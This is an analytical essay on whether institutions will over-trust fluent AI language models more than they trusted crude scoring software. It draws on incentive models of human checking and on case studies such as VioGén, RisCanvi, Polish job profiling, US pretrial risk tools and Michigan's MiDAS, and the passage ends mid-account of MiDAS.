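# Whether fluent AI will receive more unearned institutional deference than crude software did

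## What unearned deference means and how it can be measured

Courts, police forces, benefits offices and employers have acted on the output of computer systems for decades, and some of that output was wrong. Most of the systems were crude software, meaning programs that apply fixed rules or simple statistics and return a figure, a flag or a score without giving reasons. Institutions are now adopting fluent AI, meaning language models that answer in well-formed, reasoned and confident prose. Will they place more unearned trust in it than they did in crude software? If so, will that unearned trust shrink or grow as the models get better?

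Institutional deference means that an institution acts on a system's output without an independent check, whether because of staff habit, organisational practice or legal rule. The term describes conduct, so a clerk who dislikes a system but stamps its output anyway defers as much as one who admires it. For this reason, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, an action.

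Unearned deference is deference beyond what a system's reliability on the task at hand justifies. A language model's skill at summarising case files does not justify relying on it to calculate rent arrears. The claim that fluent AI will receive more unearned deference than crude software did therefore compares the excess deference given to each. An agency could accept a language model's answers more often than it accepted the old scoring tool's and still show less unearned deference, if the model was right that much more often.

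### Where deference arises

The most familiar case is a single member of staff who accepts an output. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not detect it, from commission errors, where people wrongly follow a machine's directive. If software flags suspect benefit claims, staff make an omission error when they leave a fraudulent claim unopened because it wasn't flagged, and a commission error when they stop an honest claimant's payments because of a flag. Research on AI advice uses simpler terms. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) defines overreliance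 as accepting incorrect AI output and underreliance as rejecting correct output.

An organisation can also build deference into a process, even if none of its staff are credulous. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this when it examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers described the tools as decision support because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review every score but concentrated on the candidates the tool had marked green, and rejected those marked red after only a glance. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager had made them.

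The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making updated in March 2026, describes a real check as one by a person who reviews the decision before it takes effect, has the authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and considers the relevant facts. Occasional spot checks do not qualify, since they leave the decisions in between unchecked. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) treats a process as in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, whether the machine runs a rule-based program or AI. Staff with the formal power to override a system may also not use it, because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right.

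Legal rules can also require deference. A court or a statute may presume that a computer's output is correct, which leaves the person who disputes it to find the fault, often without access to the program. English criminal courts applied such a presumption while the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters using figures from Horizon, its accounting software. Legislators can also try to limit deference, as in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

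Evidence about staff, procedures or law does not settle anything about the other two. An official who catches most of the mistakes in a laboratory test may catch none with forty files to clear before lunch. Sceptical staff will still act on every output if the procedure gives them no way to refuse, and a presumption in the law of evidence applies whatever the judge thinks of computers. A credulous clerk does little damage if a second office re-examines the file. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of checking, from the person who corrects one output to the developers who look for faults across many and the compliance officers who enforce the rules.

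### When deference is earned

Deferring to a reliable system is sensible, much like taking a doctor's word. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the track-record argument that if a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts, and mixing in your own evidence risks making you less accurate. Lange thinks this argument has limits for AI, partly because AI systems show few of the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation or self-doubt. He proposes that users defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when evidence points to bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or when the user knows something the system plausibly did not consider. The last case must come up often in public offices, where officials may meet applicants in person.

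Acting on one wrong answer does not prove that the deference was unearned. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI explanations, separates two standards that researchers had tended to conflate. Under outcome-graded reliance, a person errs by accepting any recommendation that proves wrong. Under strategy-graded reliance, a person is judged on whether they followed the AI when it had the better chance of being right. Suppose the human is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. Following the AI is the right policy, yet the outcome standard would count it as a mistake the one time in 100,000 that the AI errs. Or suppose the AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Under the outcome standard, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nothing distinguished them beforehand.

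A charge of unearned deference is a criticism of an institution's strategy, specifically its policy of not checking a system, given what it knew or could have found out about that system. The weak point in justifying such a policy is the estimate of relative accuracy, because an institution that never tested its system has no good estimate.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to calculate a similar idea. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The benchmark is the same probability for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies on the AI if their probability is above the benchmark and under-relies if it is below.

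They also divide the loss from bad decisions into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases, which can happen even when an institution defers at the right rate. For example, two officers may each side with the system in 70% of disagreements, but one may be much better at choosing when to do so.

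### Error acceptance and uncaught errors

The error acceptance rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that people act on. Uncaught errors are the wrong outputs that pass into decisions, per thousand decisions. If $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $a$ the error acceptance rate, and each decision rests on one output, then uncaught errors are

$$U = 1000 \times e \times a$$

A better model lowers $e$. If its competence leads people to check less, $a$ rises, and the product $ea$, the rate of uncaught errors, can rise or fall. If mistakes become ten times rarer but staff let through twice as large a share of them, uncaught errors fall by four fifths even though the error acceptance rate doubles. For someone whose case the system got wrong, the error acceptance rate is the chance that nobody corrects it. The ministry that runs the scheme will care more about uncaught errors.

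The number of decisions complicates this measurement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-loss domains, describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications because developers use AI. Better screening halves the agency's harmful approvals per thousand decisions, but the total still rises by half.

Neither figure shows by itself that deference was unearned. An institution that always follows a system has an error acceptance rate of 100%, even if the system is so accurate that checking it would waste money. Judging whether the deference was unearned also requires knowing how many errors an independent check would have caught, and at what cost. Both figures also give a misspelt name the same weight as a wrongful arrest.

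A subtler problem is that the official might have made the same mistake alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreement on how to count such cases. Ten studies used the traditional count, which treats every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten used a stricter count, which excludes cases where the person's first answer was already wrong in the same way. The stricter count needs a first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies had participants decide before they saw the advice. In an agency where the output arrives with the file, there is no first answer to compare, so a count of accepted errors will mix the machine's influence with ordinary human error.

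Language models make the counting harder still. A crude tool's flag is either right or wrong, but a four-page memo can have accurate facts and faulty logic, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a reader may rely on one part of it and reject another. Anyone measuring deference has to decide whether to count by memo, paragraph or single claim, and any comparison between an old scoring tool and a new language model depends on that choice.

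### Why the override rate is not enough

An agency can usually collect a different figure more easily: the override rate, the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that officials reject or change. It lumps good overrides together with bad ones. Writing $w$ for the share of correct outputs that officials wrongly reject, the override rate is

$$e(1-a) + (1-e)w$$

and one number cannot pin down three unknowns. Say the rate is 2%. Perhaps the system errs 2% of the time and officials catch every mistake. Perhaps it errs 20% of the time and they catch a tenth, so that 180 wrong outputs per thousand go through. Or they catch none of those mistakes and spend all their overrides on correct outputs, rejecting 2.5% of them.

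Raees and Papangelis object to two common experimental measures, the agreement fraction (how often people agree with the AI) and the switch fraction (how often they change their answer after seeing its advice), because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct. A high override rate does not prove good supervision either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for reviewing individual cases, the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spent, alongside the rates.

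A better test uses outputs whose correctness the tester already knows. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors, which show how closely people's reliance matches the correctness of the outputs. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) applies this idea to organisations, and suggests that artificially varying whether the AI or the human performs better could in theory reveal both over-reliance and under-reliance. Without such tests, someone must review past decisions to establish which outputs were wrong, which is slow and may never happen for refusals that nobody appealed.

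### Will the gap widen?

People who expect fluent AI to receive more unearned deference than crude software received point first to its style. Readers treat citations, structure and an assured tone as signs of expertise, but a language model can present a hallucination, a false statement such as an invented source, in the same assured prose as a true one. A bare risk score has none of these signs. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) raises the same concern about the reasoning steps that many models display, which may lead people to credit the models with superior knowledge.

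Competence also encourages deference. Each correct answer gives people a reason to skip the next check, and the mistakes that remain are rarer and more plausible. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. A model that does many things well also leads people to trust it on the things it does badly. But the gap between deference and reliability widens only if deference rises faster.

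Sceptics reply that officials rarely resisted crude software either. If officials followed bare scores nearly all the time, fluency can hardly increase their deference, which probably comes from workload, procedure and law rather than from how well an answer is written. Sceptics also note that better systems make fewer errors. Even if officials accept everything, uncaught errors fall as accuracy rises, and deference that was unearned at one level of accuracy may be earned at a higher one. Much of the dispute comes from using two different measures. For the same model in the same office, the first camp could be right about the error acceptance rate and the sceptics right about uncaught errors.

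Finally, AI attracts suspicion. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to ignore accurate recommendations from a machine, sometimes because they have seen it make a mistake. Language models have a public reputation for making things up, which may lead people to check their output in ways they never checked an accounting program's. If so, at least among professionals who know their subject, people are more likely to reject good advice than to defer too much.

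## Formal models of checking as a system improves

In a hypothetical example, an agency makes 1,000 decisions, each based on one output from a computer system. Its crude tool produces 200 wrong outputs and staff catch 180, so 20 errors pass into decisions. The agency then buys a fluent system that produces only 30 wrong outputs, but staff have come to expect good answers and catch just 6, so 24 pass. A later version produces 10 wrong outputs, and all 10 pass because nobody checks. The error acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that staff fail to catch, can therefore climb from 10% to 80% to 100% while the number of uncaught errors rises slightly and then falls by more than half.

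If nobody checked the crude tool's output either, 200 errors got through at the start, and each new system is a large improvement.

| System | Wrong outputs | Caught | Uncaught | Error acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude tool, staff check | 200 | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Crude tool, nobody checks | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| Fluent system, staff check a little | 30 | 6 | 24 | 80% |
| Better fluent system, nobody checks | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

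Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write the rate of uncaught errors, $ea$ in the earlier notation, as

$$p(1-q)$$

where $p$ is the system's error rate and $q$ is the chance that a person catches and corrects a wrong output. Since $1-q$, the error acceptance rate, cannot go above 1, the harm that an upgrade can do is limited. Staff who caught 90% of the crude tool's errors can at worst become ten times as lax. So once the new system errs less than a tenth as often as the old one, uncaught errors must be lower than they were, however careless the staff. In the example, an upgrade can do net harm only while the new system makes between 20 and 200 mistakes per thousand. If staff caught only half of the crude tool's errors, halving the error rate is enough to rule out harm, and if they caught none, any improvement helps. The prediction that uncaught errors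 will grow therefore needs officials to have checked crude software well.

### Why pay for accuracy stops working

People can stop checking AI output carefully even if they aren't gullible. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, in 2025 called the reason the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because they spend their effort checking output that is almost always right.

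Suppose an AI tool makes a mistake in a file with probability $p$. Checking the file costs an employee £1 worth of effort and always reveals any mistake, which the employee then corrects. The employer cannot see whether the employee checked, only whether the finished file is correct, and pays $R$ for each correct file. An employee who checks earns $R$ every time, while one who doesn't check earns $R$ with probability $1-p$. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if $pR$ is more than £1. To make it worthwhile, the employer must pay more than £5 per file with a crude tool that is wrong 20% of the time, and more than £100 with a fluent system that is wrong 1% of the time.

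If one file in 100 contains a mistake, finding a mistake takes an average of 100 checks, or £100 of effort. If a wrong decision does £50 of damage, checking costs more than it saves, and the agency's deference is earned. If it does £1,000 of damage, the checks are worth doing, but paying staff for accuracy to get them done would cost £10,000. The agency therefore stops checking, and its deference is unearned even though nobody there has misjudged anything. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational manager may respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

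Two earlier models are related to this idea. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which more accurate AI reduces human effort and can lower joint performance, and tests it on 181 recruiters. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by Susan Athey and her co-authors, who found that a firm may do better leaving a decision to a person who is less accurate than the AI, because having the authority gives that person a reason to pay attention.

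*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models how checking can lapse abruptly, so a manager who watches for a gradual decline may never see one. In the model, a worker decides how many tasks to hand to the AI and how hard to check the results. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks handed over, so the best choice is almost always to hand over all of them or none. A tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can separate workers who check carefully from those who don't check at all. A better AI can then make it rational for poor checkers to hand over everything, which lowers the value the institution gets from them, even as it gets more value from good checkers.

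Yin and colleagues formalised the paradox in two theorems. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least $C/p$, where $p$ is the error rate and $C$ depends on how much effort the employer wants. Cutting the error rate to a twentieth raises that minimum twentyfold, as in the move from £5 to £100. The other theorem covers every payment that depends only on observed accuracy, including bonuses for high scores, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with a colleague. Spot checks don't solve the problem, because an idle worker's file is nearly always correct when inspected. For workers indifferent to risk, the minimum under this theorem grows only with $\log(1/p)$. It less than triples between an error rate of 20% and one of 1%, but it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

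The logarithmic result may be less restrictive than it appears. Its proof requires a single pay schedule that keeps people working at every error rate, but employers can change the schedule when the system changes. In the example, the agency could pay £158 for each batch of 100 files that turns out to contain no error, and nothing otherwise. An employee who checks nothing has a 37% chance of the bonus, worth about £58 on average. One who checks every file is sure of the bonus and also ends up with £58 after £100 of effort. Checking therefore breaks even at £1.58 a file instead of £100. Few public offices could run such a scheme, because someone would have to establish that all 100 files were right. Still, the paradox seems to depend partly on how people are paid.

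### Planting errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to stop the reward from depending on how often the system errs. For a random fraction $\rho$ of tasks, the employer deliberately shows the worker a wrong output whose correct answer the employer already knows. Anyone who corrects it receives a bonus $b$. The worker's best level of effort $e$ then satisfies

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

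where $\mu(b)$ is the value of the bonus to the worker, $q'(e)$ is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and $c'(e)$ is the cost of that effort. The system's own error rate $p$ does not appear. In the £1 example, the agency could plant an error in one file in twenty and pay £20 for each one an employee catches. Every check is then worth £1 on average, whether the system errs once in five files or once in five thousand.

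Planting errors works only if staff cannot recognise them before checking. If they can, they will check those files and ignore the rest. If they are unsure, they will still put some effort into ordinary files, in proportion to how likely they think each is to contain a planted error. Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. An employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do at scale but may produce errors unlike the system's own. It can also reuse real mistakes that staff corrected in the past, which are hard to tell from new ones, but a very accurate system makes few of them.

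The experiments used simulated workers, so nobody has yet shown that real clerks respond this way. In one simulation the workers put in only a quarter to three quarters of the effort the employer had expected, and the method still beat the alternatives. A benefits office, unlike a data-labelling firm, would have to retrieve every planted error its staff missed before it reached a claimant. The planted errors would also give the office the test of reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend.

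### Overrating the system

Staff in these models know exactly how often the system fails. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens when they don't. Their worker has a fixed amount of time $C$, and spends $t_0$ setting up each project and $t$ reviewing what the AI produced. The AI succeeds alone with probability $1-e^{-\alpha s}$. Here $s$ is its scale, meaning roughly the logarithm of its size or computing power, and $\alpha$ measures how well scale turns into success on this kind of task. If the AI fails, the worker repairs the output with probability $1-e^{-t}$. A project therefore fails with probability $e^{-\alpha s}\times e^{-t}$, which is $p(1-q)$ in different notation. The worker chooses $t$ to maximise the number of successful projects:

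$$R = \left(1-e^{-\alpha s-t}\right)\frac{C}{t+t_0}$$

The worker can see the scale, since it shows in the model's version or price, but has to guess $\alpha$.

In this model, when workers judge the AI's ability accurately, a more capable AI always helps. They review each project less, take on more projects and complete more of them successfully. If they overestimate its ability, they reduce their effort faster than the AI's improvement justifies. Once the overestimate passes a threshold, there is a range of ability in which a more capable AI lowers total output, and at some point in that range the worker and AI together do worse than the worker would alone.

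For example, a worker has 100 hours, and each project takes one hour to set up. Working alone, the worker does best by spending about 1.15 hours on each project after set-up, which allows 47 projects, of which 32 succeed. With an AI that succeeds 21% of the time, a worker who knows that rate reviews each project for 0.8 hours and completes 56, of which 36 succeed. A worker who believes the AI succeeds half the time sees no point in reviewing and completes 100 projects, of which 21 succeed. This worker's output rises as the AI improves, and exceeds 32 successes once the AI succeeds more than 32% of the time. The loss from overrating the AI disappears when its success rate reaches 50%, because skipping review is then the best plan anyway.

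Underrating the AI does less harm than overrating it. People review more than they need to and finish fewer projects, so output rises with the AI's capability more slowly than it could, but it never falls.

Qi and Wang count successes and don't penalize failures, which suits a sales team better than a benefits office. In the same example, the lone worker fails on 32% of projects, while the well-informed worker with the 21% AI fails on 36%, because taking on more projects and reviewing each one less produces more successes. As the AI improves, the failure rate keeps rising until it reaches 50%, when the AI is good enough that the worker stops reviewing, and then it falls. So staff with perfectly accurate beliefs who aim for volume can produce the same pattern as the agency's 20, 24 and 10.

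Wrong beliefs about AI may also last. Qi and Wang point out that performance varies from task to task, so people learn little from one experience about the next, and that new models arrive before people have learnt the limits of the old ones. People also tend to find out whether a recommendation was right only if they followed it.

### From one good answer to the next

People likely overrate models because of how they generalise from what they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how a person who sees a model answer one question rightly or wrongly revises their estimate of how it will do on another. For example, people expect a model that handles college physics to manage school arithmetic, but they draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

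Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which users would not expect. A user who tests the first model learns to give it only arithmetic, and it is never wrong. A user who tests the second concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If those come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it does at least as well as the first model on every question. They prove that this can happen with any such pair, as long as neither model is always right or always wrong.

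To find out how people generalise in practice, researchers asked participants in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would lead to a change and sampled more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

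They then used the predicted changes in belief to simulate where people would choose to use each of several language models. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences but worse when the consequences were serious, because a short interaction left people overconfident about the largest models. The models date from the time of GPT-4, so the ranking is out of date, and participants saw one answer where an official would see hundreds. But the mechanism doesn't depend on either fact. It also matters for the comparison with crude software, because a program that only calculates rent arrears gives nobody a reason to trust it with a legal question.

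### Losing the skill to check

So far $q$ has depended on effort, but it also depends on ability, which fades without use. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI fails with probability $\pi$, leaving a worker to do the task unaided. The firm chooses $h$, the share of the workflow it routes through the worker. Workers lose skill when the AI does the job for them and gain it by staying involved, above all through practice when the AI fails. If the firm leaves a worker out entirely, the worker's skill erodes in proportion to $1-\pi$, so it erodes faster when the AI is more reliable.

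That effect is modest by itself. Cutting the failure rate from 20% to 1% speeds up the erosion by about a quarter. The larger problem is the amount of involvement that keeps skill steady:

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of erosion and $\phi$ the rate of learning. As failures become rarer, the required share rises towards 1. Meanwhile a single firm's reason to involve workers weakens, because it expects to need them less. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, who runs a compliance firm, puts illustrative values into the formula. For radiology, with an assumed failure rate of 10%, the required share is 92%. Keeping his other values and lowering the failure rate to 1% gives 99%. These are calibrations, with no direct measurement behind them.

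The result depends on how people learn. In one of the alternatives Singh and colleagues consider, workers learn in proportion to how often the AI works, and the required share is the same at every level of reliability. A trainee who studies a good system's correct answers may learn this way, but a clerk who clicks "approve" on them probably doesn't. The formula also makes erosion depend on the gap between the worker and the AI, so a person forgets faster if the AI is more capable. That is hard to believe as a claim about memory.

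Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much practice and training to pay for. While the checker works, a better checker leaves fewer extra errors for each unit of human skill to catch, so a cost-minimising organisation maintains less of that skill. In their simulation, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the one with the weakest. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the best checker detects 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the one with the weakest. The organisations start rebuilding skill immediately, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to about 6 percentage points.

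Over a long run that includes the interruptions, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% against 15.0% for the comparison organisation. Its misses are concentrated in the periods when the checker is down, when it misses 41.3% against 23.0%. Gan and Gan assume in this comparison that the organisation bears the full cost of its mistakes. Public agencies often don't, since much of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the claimant. In a run with a middling checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors at the start of an interruption, against 50% for one that bears all of it.

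Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but a change in patients or effort could also explain the fall, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed that introducing AI caused it.

### Where the assumptions give way

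The incentive models assume that workers weigh costs and benefits. Many officials check outputs because of professional pride or fear of embarrassment, which keeps $q$ above what their pay would predict. Others look at a wrong output and miss the error because of automation bias. A bonus for catching planted errors can motivate officials to look, but it does little for those who look and still defer to the machine.

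The assumption that pay depends on accuracy fits the public sector less well, because most officials draw a fixed salary. Taken literally, the contracting model implies that a salaried official with nothing at stake makes no effort under any system. Such an official would have accepted the crude tool's output too, so the error acceptance rate was already 100% and better AI means fewer wrong decisions. The paradox can widen the gap only if accuracy mattered to staff at the start. It often does, because errors can lead to appeals, discipline or dismissal. These are penalties, and Yin and colleagues allow only payments of zero or more. An employer who could fine a worker £100 for each wrong file would need to pay only about £1 a file to get the better system checked. However, the threat works only if errors come to light, and the institution has to want them found. De Chiara, Manna and Singh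 (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, conclude from their model that making the operators of AI systems liable for harm can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems.

The contracting model also assumes a single, stable error rate $p$. Real errors cluster, which can help or hurt. Suppose the better system's 10 mistakes all fall in 50 files of a recognisable type. The error rate in those files is 20%, the same as the crude tool's, so £5 a file is again enough to get them checked. Knowledge at Wharton accordingly recommends systems that are predictably weak at some tasks over systems that are uniformly good. The paradox therefore requires errors that are unpredictable as well as rare, and whether fluent answers give any sign of their weak spots is an empirical question. Error rates can also jump. If a change in the benefit rules raises the better system's mistakes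 from 10 to 100 per thousand files after staff have stopped checking, all 100 get through, five times as many as under the crude tool.

Finally, the example holds the cost of checking fixed while the system improves. A bare risk score comes with no reasoning to inspect, so an official has to work through the case again to check it. If a language model quotes the relevant rule and links to the document, an official may be able to confirm its answer in seconds. If that cut the cost of a check from £1 to 5p, the £5 payment that was enough for the crude tool would also be enough at an error rate of 1%. But if the remaining mistakes are hard to find in a plausible four-page memo, and a proper check takes £3 of effort, the payment would have to be at least £300.

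## How officials treated crude software

In the models above, a better system can increase uncaught errors only if officials checked the old one well. Records of how officials used crude software suggest that many did not. Polish job counsellors, Spanish police officers and Catalan prison staff changed few of the scores they received, and a Michigan agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without anyone reading the files. American judges are the main exception, since many ignored risk scores.

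### Scores that staff could change

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, frontline staff entered each person's demographic details and answers from a computer-based interview. Each entry scored between 0 and 8, and the total determined the person's profile, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of the unemployed fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third.

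Counsellors could change a profile but reportedly did so in fewer than 1% of cases. They had little basis for judging when a profile was wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that restricted access to such algorithms often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the statistical model was sound or the data reliable. Accepting a profile took no effort, while changing it presumably meant replacing an official score with a personal opinion that the counsellor might have to defend. Claimants could not easily challenge a profile either. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and claimants, called for a right to appeal against the result.

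But a counsellor who disagreed with the system could also steer its result by picking a different answer in the interview, and no override would appear in the statistics. HIIG reports that the questions sounded open but the answers came from fixed lists, with 22 options for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. The counsellor listened to the reply and picked an entry. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its set answers from the jobseeker, as a safeguard against abuse. How many counsellors steered results this way is unknown.

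Spain's VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Police officers enter her answers to a series of questions, and the software returns a risk level that determines her protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. They could raise it if they thought the danger was greater. A higher score meant more work for the force, because women with the lowest scores get an occasional discreet check and those with the highest get an alarm button. An officer who left a low score alone avoided that work and could point to the software if the woman was later attacked.

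Outsiders had difficulty judging the accuracy of the score. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that its algorithm was simple and gave more weight to factors that studies had linked to repeat violence, but he would not disclose the formula. Eticas, a Spanish foundation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free, confidential audit several times from 2018 without success, so it reverse-engineered the system. Only 35% of women knew their risk score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, so the others could hardly dispute theirs.

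The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the VioGén algorithm rated "low risk" in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. They held her husband that night, but he was free the next day and killed her seven weeks later. Her death alone does not prove that the deference was unearned. That depends on how often women with low scores are attacked, and how much better an officer with time to look into the case would have done. The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall, so ignoring the scores might have led to more deaths.

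Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Justice system professionals make the final decision on parole and need not agree with the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* found that they agree with it in the great majority of cases, reportedly disagreeing about 3% of the time. The consequences of disagreeing are not documented, but because the score is central to the parole process, professionals who disagree with it probably have to justify their decision.

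The legal study *El Estado algorítmico* ("The algorithmic state") treats VioGén and RisCanvi as proof that human oversight fails in practice, but the evidence on RisCanvi is weaker. Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If the experts and the tool weigh similar facts about an inmate with similar skill, they will often agree even if nobody defers, and some of the deference that does occur may be earned.

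RisCanvi scores were also often missing. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, of whom 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had either never assessed them or let the assessment lapse after six months. Override rates leave out these cases because there was no score to override.

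### Judges and risk scores

In the United States, judges use risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Kentucky made its tool mandatory in 2011, hoping to reduce the jail population. According to The Intercept (2020), which cites a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

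Virginia adopted a risk tool for sentencing statewide in 2002. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges ignored the tool's recommendations. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, surveyed Virginia's judges and considered whether a shortage of local treatment programmes might be part of the reason.

Judges also differ in how often they follow risk assessment tools. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that, when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The judges who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Polish counsellors could not have varied this much if together they changed fewer than 1% of profiles.

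Judges and job counsellors differ in professional status. A judge's job is to decide, and no manager can discipline a judge for departing from a score. Judges also have the defendant's record and the charge, and had been making these decisions for years before the tool arrived, so they can compare the score with their own opinion. A job counsellor is an employee applying a ministry's scheme, and may have no view of a claimant until the computer produces a profile.

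Judges may also follow a recommendation to avoid blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may end up in the newspapers, while nobody notices when a judge jails a person who would have done no harm. Albright, an economist, models two ways a recommendation could change what judges do. It could improve their predictions of misconduct, or it could make visible mistakes less damaging to them, because a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame. If the second effect is strong, judges will follow even a tool that gives them no new information.

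Fear of blame can therefore lead officials to accept a score or reject it, depending on how well the score protects them from it. A Spanish officer who accepts a low score can defend the decision by citing the force's own procedure. Kentucky elects its judges, and a voter angry about a release may not care what the software recommended. This may partly explain why the effect faded, although judges could also have lost interest in the tool or come to distrust it.

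The judges acted independently of the tool, but that does not prove they checked it well. If the tool predicted misconduct better than they did, many of their departures from it were mistakes, and people sat in jail because of them.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraud. The University of Michigan (2024) lists the system's aims as greater efficiency, less fraud and more revenue. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs how it worked from court documents and interviews with lawyers. MiDAS searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to an electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which many people no longer had reason to open, and allowed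 ten days for a reply. A letter announcing a finding of fraud followed. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from people's wages and tax refunds.

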